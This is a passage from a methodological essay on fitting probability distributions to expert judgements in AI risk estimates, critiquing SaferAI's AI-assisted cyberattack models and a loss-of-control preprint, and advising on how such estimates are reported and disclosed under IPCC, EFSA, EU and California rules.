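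Choosing the best action can be easier than determining whether the risk exceeds a threshold. With the costs above, safeguards are the best option whenever expected damage is between $400 million and $1,400 million. The log-uniform and lognormal fits give $420 million and $525 million, which are on opposite sides of the threshold, but safeguards are the best option for both. Safeguards are also best for seven of the nine combinations of middle and tail, while allowing the release is best for the two with the lowest expected damage.

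## Checking a published estimate: models of AI-assisted cyberattack

The running example has one expert and at most two uncertain inputs. Published models have many of both, but a reader can check them in the same way. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack. Murray and colleagues describe the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the results. The main conclusion to test is that AI assistance raises expected damage in seven of the nine attack scenarios.

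### From benchmark tasks to dollars

Each model covers one combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The attackers range from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. The scenarios are phishing, data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial of service, ransomware against small and large companies, disruption of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage.

The researchers first used incident reports and other records to estimate each factor, assuming attackers get no useful help from AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. The researchers split the probability of success into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker objectives such as "initial access" and "lateral movement". An attack succeeds only if every stage in the model succeeds.

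To bring in AI, they used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark, each standing for an AI system that can reliably solve nothing harder. They report results at three levels:

- **baseline:** attackers get no useful help from AI
- **state of the art:** attackers have the best systems of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench
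- **saturation:** attackers have a hypothetical system that reliably solves every task

Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Each expert made 50 three-point estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks, in two rounds. To save time, the researchers didn't ask about stages that already succeed at least 85% of the time. For the other eight scenarios, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

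The researchers then fitted a beta distribution to each probability and a PERT distribution to each quantity. Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and computes annual damage. The simulation has only one loop, so the spread of the results reflects epistemic uncertainty alone.

### What the models found

With state-of-the-art AI, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven scenarios, most in amateur phishing. It fell in espionage and ransomware against large companies. The estimates were significantly higher at saturation than with state-of-the-art AI. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The researchers call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

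Human and simulated experts both estimated the small-company ransomware scenario, and the humans expected a much larger increase from AI. The gap reached more than a factor of ten. Readers need to know where it comes from because simulated experts supplied the AI-assisted values for the other eight scenarios.

### A maximum that no expert gave

Murray and colleagues chose beta distributions because they suit probabilities of success, can be strongly skewed in either direction, and exclude impossible values. These are good reasons when the quantity is a probability, which cannot exceed 100%. The methodology paper gives baseline estimates for three stages of a ransomware attack: 50% for execution, 70% for privilege escalation and 90% for collection. Multiplying these best guesses gives 31.5%. Beta curves that peak at the best guesses and roughly match the stated intervals have means of about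 50%, 61% and 87%, which multiply to 27%, a modest difference.

Damage has no such natural limit. The researchers model it with a PERT distribution, whose mean is (minimum + 4 × mode + maximum) ÷ 6. They set the mode to the best guess and adjust the minimum and maximum until the curve fits the expert's interval. The stated bounds are therefore quantiles of the distribution, and its minimum and maximum lie further out.

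They can't lie much further out, however. A PERT curve is most skewed when its mode is at its minimum, and even then the 95th percentile is 45% of the way from the minimum to the maximum. For a quantity that can't be negative, the maximum is therefore at most 2.2 times the 95th percentile, and the average within the top 5% is at most 1.2 times the 95th percentile. In the lognormal fit of the running example, that average was three times the 95th percentile, which a PERT curve couldn't reach with any set of answers.

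Suppose the expert in the running example gives a best guess of $1 million and is 90% sure that average damage lies between $0.05 million and $20 million. A PERT curve that matches the upper bound differs from the lognormal almost everywhere else:

| | PERT, best guess as mode | Lognormal, best guess as median |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile ($m) | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Median ($m) | 6.2 | 1 |
| 95th percentile ($m) | 20 | 20 |
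| Average within the top 5% ($m) | 24 | 60 |
| Maximum ($m) | 42 | None |
| Expected annual damage, 100 attacks | $770 million | $525 million |
| Chance of more than $5 billion a year | 0 | 1.6% |

The PERT curve gives catastrophes zero probability, yet it produces the higher expected damage. It can't put enough probability near zero to match an expert who thinks in multiples, so it misses the lower bound by a factor of 12 and shifts the middle of the distribution upwards. So a bounded family doesn't always make an estimate too low. The error depends on how skewed the expert's beliefs are and on what they meant by "best guess". The researchers cite evidence that people tend to report the mode, but an expert who meant the median would reject this curve.

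### When a narrower interval looks like lower risk

In two scenarios, giving attackers AI reduced expected damage, which seems odd. The companion study offers two explanations that probably work together. First, the language model often predicted in its rationales that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Second, its intervals tended to be much narrower and more symmetric than the baseline intervals, even though those were in the prompt.

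The PERT formula shows how the second effect works. Suppose the baseline for damage has a minimum of zero, a mode of $1 million and a maximum of $20 million, which gives a mean of $4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI would raise the most likely value to $1.5 million, with a range that implies a minimum of $0.5 million and a maximum of $4 million. Expected damage falls by more than half, to $1.75 million, even though the most likely value has risen by half.

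The same thing happened to individual factors in the data theft, stolen access and denial-of-service scenarios, but increases in other factors outweighed it, so the increases reported for those scenarios may be too small. The count of seven out of nine therefore depends partly on the shape of the intervals, and might well be higher if the shapes were consistent.

The bias can also go the other way. If an expert kept the best guess at $1 million but raised the maximum from a baseline of $4 million to $20 million, the mean would triple from $1.3 million to $4 million. This could be a sound inference, because a wider range of possible harm raises expected harm. But a reader would want to know how much of the reported increase comes from higher best guesses and how much from wider intervals. Keeping each factor's baseline shape and moving only the best guess would be one way to test this.

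The problem carries over to the researchers' breakdown of which factors drive the increase. Each factor's share is

share = ln(mean with AI ÷ baseline mean) ÷ sum of the absolute values of these logarithms

Because the formula uses means, a change in the width of an interval shows up as a contribution from AI.

### How well the simulated experts matched the humans

Murray and colleagues tested their experts, simulated by a language model, in four ways before using them. The model identified which Cybench tasks were harder from their descriptions. Its estimates of attackers' success generally rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task. The estimates also changed in sensible directions when the researchers varied the attacker's skill or the target's defences, and they closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. In a further check, estimates based on Cybench and BountyBench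 scores for the same AI systems were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. One cybersecurity expert later reviewed all the simulated values for implausible ones.

These tests cover the level and direction of the estimates. None of them checks whether the intervals have the right width or skew, and those features caused the apparent falls in risk. The comparison on small-company ransomware shows the difference:

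| | Human experts | Simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of success | The reference | Within 6% of the humans on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Numbers of attackers and attempts, and damage | The reference | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Disagreement within the group | Larger | Smaller |
| Total risk as benchmark tasks get harder | Rises steadily | Sometimes falls |
| Tail of total risk as AI improves | Gets heavier | No clear pattern |

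The second row could explain much of the tenfold gap in total risk. If two of the quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. The fourth row shows a clear inconsistency, because the prompt describes an AI system that can solve the harder task and all the easier ones. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have helped them stay consistent.

The human answers aren't a reliable standard either. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every task. The researchers also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider intervals, as they arguably should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some intervals are a poor guide to how unusual the expert's view is.

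Expert review has a similar weakness. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve baseline probabilities in one model and sent it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This was a small test, and the reviewer knew that the model might contain false values. For the execution stage, the researchers had raised the best guess from 50% to 85%. The reviewer suggested 60%, much closer to the original, but would have narrowed the original interval from 20–90% to 40–80%.

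### What sampling one expert at a time preserves

Suppose one expert expects 50 attackers and damage of $1 million per attack, and another expects 500 attackers and $10 million. With one successful attack per attacker, their estimates of annual damage are $50 million and $5 billion, which average $2.5 billion. A simulation that drew each factor from a random expert would pair one expert's attackers with the other's damage half the time, and the average would fall to $1.5 billion. SaferAI's procedure avoids this by keeping each expert's answers together, which is a clear improvement on resampling them separately, as in Bates's survey.

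The result is a mixture that weights each expert equally, so one or two experts with very high estimates can account for most of the mean. For the human experts, the headline figure, mean total risk, was above the 75th percentile, so at least three quarters of the simulated results were below it. Recalculating the mean without each expert in turn would show how much it depends on any one of them.

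For a single expert, the model still draws the factors independently, although better chances of success should attract more attackers. The experts estimate the number of attackers separately for each level of AI, so their answers may already include this effect on average. What the simulation leaves out is that the runs with the highest success rates should also have the most attackers. The covariance formula gives the size of the error:

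true mean ÷ mean under independence = 1 + ρ × c₁ × c₂

Here ρ is the correlation between the two factors, and c₁ and c₂ are their standard deviations divided by their means. If c₁ is 1 for the number of attackers, c₂ is 0.5 for the probability of success and ρ is 0.5, expected damage should be 25% higher. Defenders may lower expected damage by investing more as their losses grow, but the models hold defences fixed.

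Another problem is that the researchers ask for the probability of each stage of an attack given success at the previous one. They argue that the earlier stages can be left out because failure at any stage ends the attack. But this works only if success at one stage guarantees that all the earlier ones succeeded. Otherwise, knowing that the earlier stages also succeeded is further evidence that the target is weak. In the earlier example of six steps that were either all likely or all unlikely, the correct overall probability was 50%. Conditioning each step on the previous one alone gives 60% for the first step and 87% for each of the rest, or 29% overall. An expert who imagines an attacker already deep inside a network will probably consider the whole history anyway, so the wording of the question may matter more than the formula.

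### Expected damage and bad years

The researchers expect to underestimate fat-tailed risks and advise modelling the tail separately. An expected value in principle already includes rare catastrophes, but the experts have to account for them mentally when they estimate average damage, and the companion study notes that this is hard to do intuitively. The PERT curve also limits how high the average could be.

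An expert who pictures ordinary ransomware cases could easily leave out a rare but very costly attack. A 1% chance each year of an attack that costs $50 billion adds $500 million to expected annual damage, which is as much as the hypothetical regulator would tolerate in total.

The single loop also means that each simulated result is an expected value for the year. If 5% of the results exceed $1 billion, there is a 5% chance that expected annual damage is above $1 billion. The chance that a particular year's damage exceeds $1 billion could be higher or lower. Murray and colleagues want their method to support claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", but that requires a second level of simulation for the variation between attacks, which they list as a possible extension.

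### What a reader can recompute

The two papers contain the risk equation, the structure of the models, the distribution families and the prompts for the simulated experts. The appendices of the companion study also give baseline and AI-assisted parameters for small-company ransomware. With these, a reader can replace the PERT curves with lognormal ones, add a correlation or raise the maximum damage, and recalculate the result for that scenario.

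The other eight scenarios are harder to check. Their results appear mainly as bar charts of the ratio between expected damage with and without AI, without the parameters needed to recompute the ratios. A reader can tell that the narrow simulated intervals bias the ratios but can't correct for that bias. The descriptions of the fitting step also don't specify which error it minimises when a curve can't match all of an expert's answers, and for a skewed quantity that choice can move the mean considerably.

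Another check would be to go back to the experts, ask them directly for total damage, and compare their answers with the model's estimate. One critic of the models argued that cybersecurity experts would do better with the direct question because they could allow for things the equation leaves out, such as attackers moving to profitable targets. The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different scenario, and that a single total wouldn't show where the risk comes from. The comparison would help settle this disagreement. In Bates's survey, the direct answer was fairly close to the product of the steps, which gave some reassurance that the chain wasn't missing much. SaferAI's researchers would like to make the same comparison but haven't yet had the time or money.

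### A bowtie model and a network for thresholds

A preprint from June 2026, by contrast, estimates the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram, which places threats on the left, the feared event in the middle and consequences on the right, with protective barriers between them. The model multiplies the probability of each of six threats by the probabilities that its barriers fail, then adds up the results. With triangular distributions for all inputs and 1,000 iterations, the median is 12.8% and the 90% interval is 11.3% to 14.4%.

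That is a very narrow interval for such an uncertain question, and the preprint treats it as a sign of robustness. Unlike most of SaferAI's results, this one is easy to check, because an appendix lists every input. The estimate is 4.3% with all the threats and barriers at their most favourable values and 30% with all of them at their least favourable. The preprint's own sensitivity test moved only the six threat probabilities, all together, and got a range from 8.2% to 17.9%, three times as wide as the 90% interval.

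The interval is narrow because the simulation draws every input independently, so high and low draws mostly cancel out. For example, better alignment techniques are a barrier against three of the threats, but the model treats them as three unrelated barriers. The triangular shape matters much less here than this independence. The input ranges also depend heavily on the analyst, who inferred many of them from general statements in the literature rather than eliciting them from experts.

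SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks. In their white paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues also propose using a Bayesian network, but to judge when an AI system is approaching an intolerable level of risk. They would combine test results, threat reports and other evidence in one network and update it as new evidence arrives. They work through the case of phishing but don't propose a definitive threshold.

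Their review of company policies found that most of the cyber thresholds AI developers have published describe what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. An estimate in dollars can't be compared with a threshold like that, however carefully someone has chosen the distributions. A network could link the two and include the missing connection between attackers' success and the number of attackers. But someone would still have to decide how much probability to give to damage beyond anything the experts were asked about.

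## Writing the report

How an analyst writes up an estimate determines which part people remember and whether others can check it. For example, readers can rerun only one of SaferAI's nine scenarios with other distributions, because the parameters for the other eight are missing.

### What belongs in the headline

The right headline depends on what happened to the conclusion when the analyst changed the distribution.

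If the conclusion holds under every defensible distribution, the analyst can state it outright in the headline, along with the range of results. If the regulator in the running example tolerated only $300 million a year, the analyst could write, "Expected annual damage exceeds $300 million under all nine distributions tested, with results from $330 million to $820 million." The sentence needs the word "tested" because the expert's answers also fit distributions with expected damage as low as $147 million.

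If the conclusion holds under some distributions and fails under others, the writer should state in the headline that the estimate doesn't settle the question, and name the assumption that would. This applies to the running example with its actual limit of $500 million. But as Jackson and colleagues point out, two models can disagree widely about annual damage and still rank the possible interventions in the same order. In the running example, requiring safeguards was the best option under both the log-uniform and the lognormal fit, so the headline could still include that finding.

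If the conclusion rests on the tail alone, the headline should say so. The chance that annual damage exceeds $10 billion is zero, 0.57% or 1.07%, depending on the distribution family, but the expert's answers support only "at most 5%". The headline should give that upper limit and add that nobody asked the expert about damage that high. Leaving the tail out would be worse. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) encourages authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to report the tails of key variables, because unlikely outcomes can have very large effects.

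In all three cases, the headline also has to say what the model covers. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many current methods in effect give lower bounds, because they model only a few of the ways AI could cause harm. So "damage from ransomware against small companies" is a safer phrase than "damage from AI".

### The running example, written up twice

The short version might read:

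> Expected annual damage is $525 million, which exceeds the $500 million limit.

The arithmetic is correct, but a reader cannot tell that the figure comes from one expert and a lognormal curve, or that the same expert's median implies damage of $100 million. The three digits also suggest more precision than the estimate has. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), advises that one or two significant figures are usually enough. Rounded to one significant figure, the estimate is $500 million, which is exactly at the limit.

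A better version is longer:

> The evidence does not show whether expected damage next year is above or below the $500 million limit. One expert judged that average damage per successful attack is as likely to be above $1 million as below it, with a 5% chance that it is below $50,000 and a 5% chance that it is above $20 million. With 100 successful attacks, expected damage is $420 million under a log-uniform distribution and $530 million under a lognormal one. Under a log-logistic distribution, which makes extreme losses more likely, it is infinite. All three distributions match the expert's answers exactly. Without an assumed distribution, the answers imply only that expected damage is at least $140 million. The decision depends on how high average damage would be if it exceeded $20 million, which nobody asked the expert. For all three shapes tested below $20 million, an answer above $58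 million would put expected damage over the limit, and an answer below $40 million would put it under.

The lower bound is $140 million because rounding $147 million up would make the statement false. The text also omits "about" and "up to", which Hart and colleagues discourage because different readers interpret them differently.

### What to disclose

The statement above fits on half a page, but readers who want to check it need more. An appendix should contain:

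| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact wording and order of the questions | A "best guess" can be a mode, a median or a mean, and a change of wording moved the AI researchers' dates by decades |
| Each expert's raw answers, without names if necessary | Readers can fit other curves and see whether one person accounts for most of the mean |
| Distribution family and fitting criterion | Different ways of fitting a lognormal to the same three answers can more than double the mean |
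| Caps, including those built into a family | A cap can put the estimate on either side of a limit |
| Assumed dependence between inputs | "Independent" is an assumption too, and a slight correlation can reverse a close result |
| Pooling rule and weights | The median and mean of the same answers can lie on opposite sides of a limit |
| Discarded or altered answers, with the rule used | Trimming extreme answers raised Bates's headline figure from 1.6% to roughly 7% |
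| Every alternative tried | Readers can't otherwise tell a stable result from a selected one |
| Code and number of simulation draws | Written descriptions of a method tend to leave out steps that matter |
| Who chose the distribution, and when | The person may have had an interest in the result, or may already have seen it |

The last entry should record whether the experts saw the fitted curves. Adamczewski notes that respondents in the survey of AI researchers typed numbers into text fields and never saw the distributions that analysts later fitted to their answers. He published his code with the survey data, so readers who disagree with his choices can change a setting and redraw the chart.

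### Choosing before seeing the result

In the running example, an analyst who chooses the distribution after seeing the results could report anything from $330 million to $820 million. Even an honest analyst can end up picking a convenient figure. Someone who expected a tolerable risk will look harder for mistakes when the result is $525 million than when it is $420 million, and a cap or a shorter tail will then seem like a sensible correction.

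The remedy is a dated plan written before the first simulation. It lists the main distribution family and the reason for choosing it, the fitting criterion, any cap and the evidence for it, the pooling rule, the rule for discarding answers, and the alternatives to run. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly advise IPCC authors to agree on a process for handling different views before a specific dispute arises. They also suggest that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them, because groups converge on a view, become overconfident in it and stay too close to earlier values. An analyst who updates last year's estimate could also stay too close to it.

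If the expert looks at the fitted curve and rejects it, as in O'Hagan's workshop on long-term illness, the analyst should change it, even if that means departing from the plan. The analyst should then report both versions, with the date and reason for the change.

The plan is more convincing if someone else holds a copy. Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. An auditor with the plan could check that the developer followed it. This has a drawback, since Jackson and colleagues expect that limits registered in advance will require simpler, more repeatable models.

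### Displays

When several experts have answered, the chart should show their individual curves as well as the combined one. A pooled curve alone doesn't show whether the experts agreed on a wide range or each gave a different narrow one. The analyst can draw every curve for five or ten experts but not for thousands, so earlier charts of the AI researchers' survey showed a random selection. Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of the responses, which works well for showing disagreement about dates. For catastrophes, this would hide the most worried quarter of respondents, so the chart should also mark a high percentile, such as the 90th.

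A table compares distribution families more clearly than a chart. It needs one row per family, with columns for the expected damage, the chance of exceeding the limit and the largest loss the family allows. The last column shows that a log-uniform fit rules out losses above a certain size.

Exceedance curves, which plot the chance of exceeding each level of damage, are the best way to show the tail, but they need logarithmic scales on both axes. On a chart 10 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres high, with linear scales and damage running to $10 billion, half of the probability in the running example lies within the first millimetre of the horizontal axis, and the lognormal and log-logistic curves end half a millimetre apart. A logarithmic vertical axis from 100% down to 0.1% widens that gap to about 9 millimetres. The analyst can mark the expert's three answers as dots and use dashed lines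 beyond the last dot to show where the assumed tail begins.

Readers can't see the mean on such a chart, so the text has to state it. Hart and colleagues advise against making people work out key numbers from a graph. They also recommend saying that a curve shows uncertainty, because most people are used to graphs of variation, such as differences between individuals. If a model includes both uncertainty and variation, the chart can show the median estimate of how attacks vary, with a band around it for the experts' uncertainty.

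### Experiments on ranges and words

Most advice on these choices is more confident than the experimental evidence supports. Hart and colleagues reviewed 57 papers and found that most studies measured how people felt about a risk after reading a message, and few tested whether they understood it. Research on subjective probabilities, the kind expert panels produce, seemed to be lacking.

In many experiments, people prefer a 30% chance of winning to a chance somewhere between 20% and 40%, so a developer who publishes a range may look less attractive than a competitor who publishes one figure. But when Frewer and colleagues tested ten statements about uncertainty in food risks, people wanted to be told about the uncertainty in full, as soon as anyone identified it. They accepted uncertainty from the scientific process more readily than uncertainty caused by government inaction. Miles and Frewer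 later found that stating uncertainty increased perceived risk more for technological hazards, such as pesticides and genetically modified food, than for natural ones such as *Salmonella*. AI is presumably a technological hazard. These findings don't establish whether ranges make people trust the source more or less, because people can want to know about uncertainty without trusting whoever reports it.

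Readers interpret a verbal qualifier more consistently when the number comes before it, so EFSA tells its assessors to always put the number first, as in "66–90% certain (likely)". Hart and colleagues want a probability attached to every range, because "between 5 and 20" could mean anything from the middle 50% of the distribution to its absolute limits. They replace "best estimate" with "central estimate", since "best" is ambiguous and may draw too much attention to one value.

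A treatment that lowers a risk from 8% to 4% can be described in relative terms, as halving the risk, or in absolute terms, as lowering it by four percentage points. Experiments suggest that the relative description sways people even when they see both, so Hart and colleagues recommend giving only absolute numbers. SaferAI's bar charts show ratios of damage with and without AI, which suits researchers who want to compare scenarios, but a summary for the public should give both amounts in dollars.

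### How the IPCC and EFSA express uncertainty

The two organisations use similar words with different definitions, and they disagree about where weak evidence belongs.

| | IPCC, 2010 | EFSA, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| "Unlikely" | 0–33% | 10–33% |
| 0–1% | "Exceptionally unlikely" | "Almost impossible" |
| Quality of the evidence | A separate confidence rating | Included in the probability as far as possible, with the rest described in words |
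| No probability available | A summary of evidence and agreement | "Inconclusive", with a description of the uncertainties |
| Which way to state a chance | Consider giving both the chance that it happens and the chance that it doesn't | For general readers, the likelier outcome |

Several of these conventions work poorly for catastrophes. On EFSA's scale, annual damage above $10 billion is "almost impossible" under the lognormal fit and "extremely unlikely" under the log-logistic, so even the verbal label depends on the distribution family. Stating only the more likely outcome, "95% certain that damage will stay below $2 billion", could also draw attention away from the 5% chance of greater damage, which a regulator most needs to consider. Giving both probabilities, as the IPCC guidance suggests, avoids this problem.

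The IPCC's confidence rating has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors base it on the evidence, which they call limited, medium or robust, and on how much the sources agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues insist that the rating is not a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. They reserve percentiles and full distributions for findings with high or very high confidence. When only an order of magnitude is available and the result is sensitive to an assumption, they ask authors to rate their confidence in that assumption as well.

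By that standard, the running example's $525 million shouldn't appear as a finding. An analyst could report the order of magnitude with low confidence and rate confidence in the assumed tail as very low. EFSA's approach would be harder to apply, because Hart and colleagues want assessors to consider uncertainty about a model's assumptions when they state their overall certainty. The expert's answers don't show how likely each distribution family is to be right. Hart and colleagues' guidance leaves out probability boxes as too specialised, but they suggest that analysts who report one-sided bounds also give the probability for a second level, so that readers don't fix on one number. For the running example, that would be a 5% to 50% chance of more than $500 million and at most a 5% chance of more than $5 billion.

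Lohn's belief and plausibility are a numerical counterpart to the IPCC's ratings. He also argues that assuming a uniform or Gaussian distribution imposes a structure that is "rarely justified".

Confidence ratings also have problems. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. According to *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, the ratings often rest on expert judgement instead of a process others could repeat. A "low confidence" rating is therefore useful only with its reasons, which the IPCC calls a traceable account. For example, a regulator who reads that a risk estimate has "low confidence, because one expert answered and nobody asked about losses above $20 million" knows what to do next.

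### Will readers repeat one number anyway?

One objection is that journalists and politicians will drop the ranges and quote a single figure, so the analyst might as well choose a good one. Coverage of the AI researchers' survey supports this prediction, since most of the articles Adamczewski checked gave only the earlier of two dates.

Adamczewski partly accepts this. He offers one combined forecast but gives two points on it, a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For readers who need something shorter, he suggests that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This is better than a single year, but without the percentages readers can easily overlook the 40% chance that the forecast leaves outside those dates.

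The report can also lead with a number that doesn't depend on the assumed distribution, so the choice of distribution can't mislead readers. In the running example, "a 5% chance of more than $2 billion" comes straight from the expert and is as easy to quote as $525 million, though it isn't the expected damage the regulator asked for.

Sometimes the law requires a plain yes or no. For routine assessments, EFSA uses standard procedures with fixed allowances for the usual uncertainties. If nothing unusual is present, assessors can report "no health concern" without qualification. A regulator of AI could likewise prescribe a default distribution family and cap for comparing estimates with a limit. The verdict would still depend on an assumption, but everyone would use the same one, and no developer could choose it to suit a result. This seems the best approach where a single number is unavoidable,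 provided the regulator publishes its reasons for the default and the report also gives the estimate under other distributions.

### What the EU Code and SB 53 require

Under the EU Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories write a framework for managing systemic risk and a report on each model, which they send to the EU's AI Office. The model report covers the results of the risk modelling and the risk estimates, and explains uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. Signatories publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code. It shows how a developer might write such a framework, with sections on what a model report contains and when to update it.

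The chapter allows methods below the state of the art only if they can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. An estimate that falls below a limit under one distribution and above it under another rules out very little, so a signatory would find it hard to defend using only one distribution.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties for certain developers: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing a new frontier model, sending catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. The public reports summarise the results of risk assessments and any third-party evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California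 Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The state receives only summaries of the assessments that cover risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Under *SB 53*, developers can submit these summaries confidentially, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to them.

Jackson and colleagues note that such rules leave the methods of assessment largely undefined. A developer could probably meet the reporting duties with the one-line version of the running example. Jackson and colleagues say SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The $1 billion threshold applies to a single event, so an analyst comparing an estimate with it also has to model how attacks vary.

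### Tracking assumptions and limiting disclosure

An estimate can become outdated soon after publication. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues propose a system that records the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence for them and a level of confidence. When new information arrives, the people who maintain the model can see which assumptions to recheck. For the running example, the record might begin like this:

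| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Reason to review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 successful attacks a year | None, chosen for simplicity | Low | An incident count far from 100 |
| Lognormal tail above $20 million | None, since nobody asked the expert | Very low | An answer to the tail question, or new data on very large losses |
| Number of attacks and damage are independent | None | Low | A new AI model that could raise both |

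Workshop participants generally agreed that events like these should trigger updates, alongside any fixed schedule. Other triggers include a newly documented attack campaign and the results of a new capability test. They didn't agree on how often to update.

A detailed model of an attack is useful to attackers as well as defenders, because it shows which steps usually fail and how much AI would help with each. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the main findings and trusted technical bodies get the detailed scenarios and parameters. Access could depend on each recipient's legal mandate and security clearance. Participants also suggested legal protection for developers who disclose a risk before they have a fix, because developers may otherwise keep quiet.

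Some participants thought a model's structure is often more useful to share than its parameter values, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. But outsiders need the values to check an assumed distribution. A reasonable compromise is to withhold the success probabilities for individual attack steps but publish the experts' answers about damage, which reveal little about how to carry out an attack. If even those answers are too sensitive, an independent body could rerun the model with other distributions and publish whether the conclusion changed. That body shouldn't also sell services to the developer, since the participants objected to anyone auditing a model they had helped to build. The distribution family, the fitting criterion and any cap on total damage would hardly help an attacker, so the risk of misuse is no reason to withhold them.
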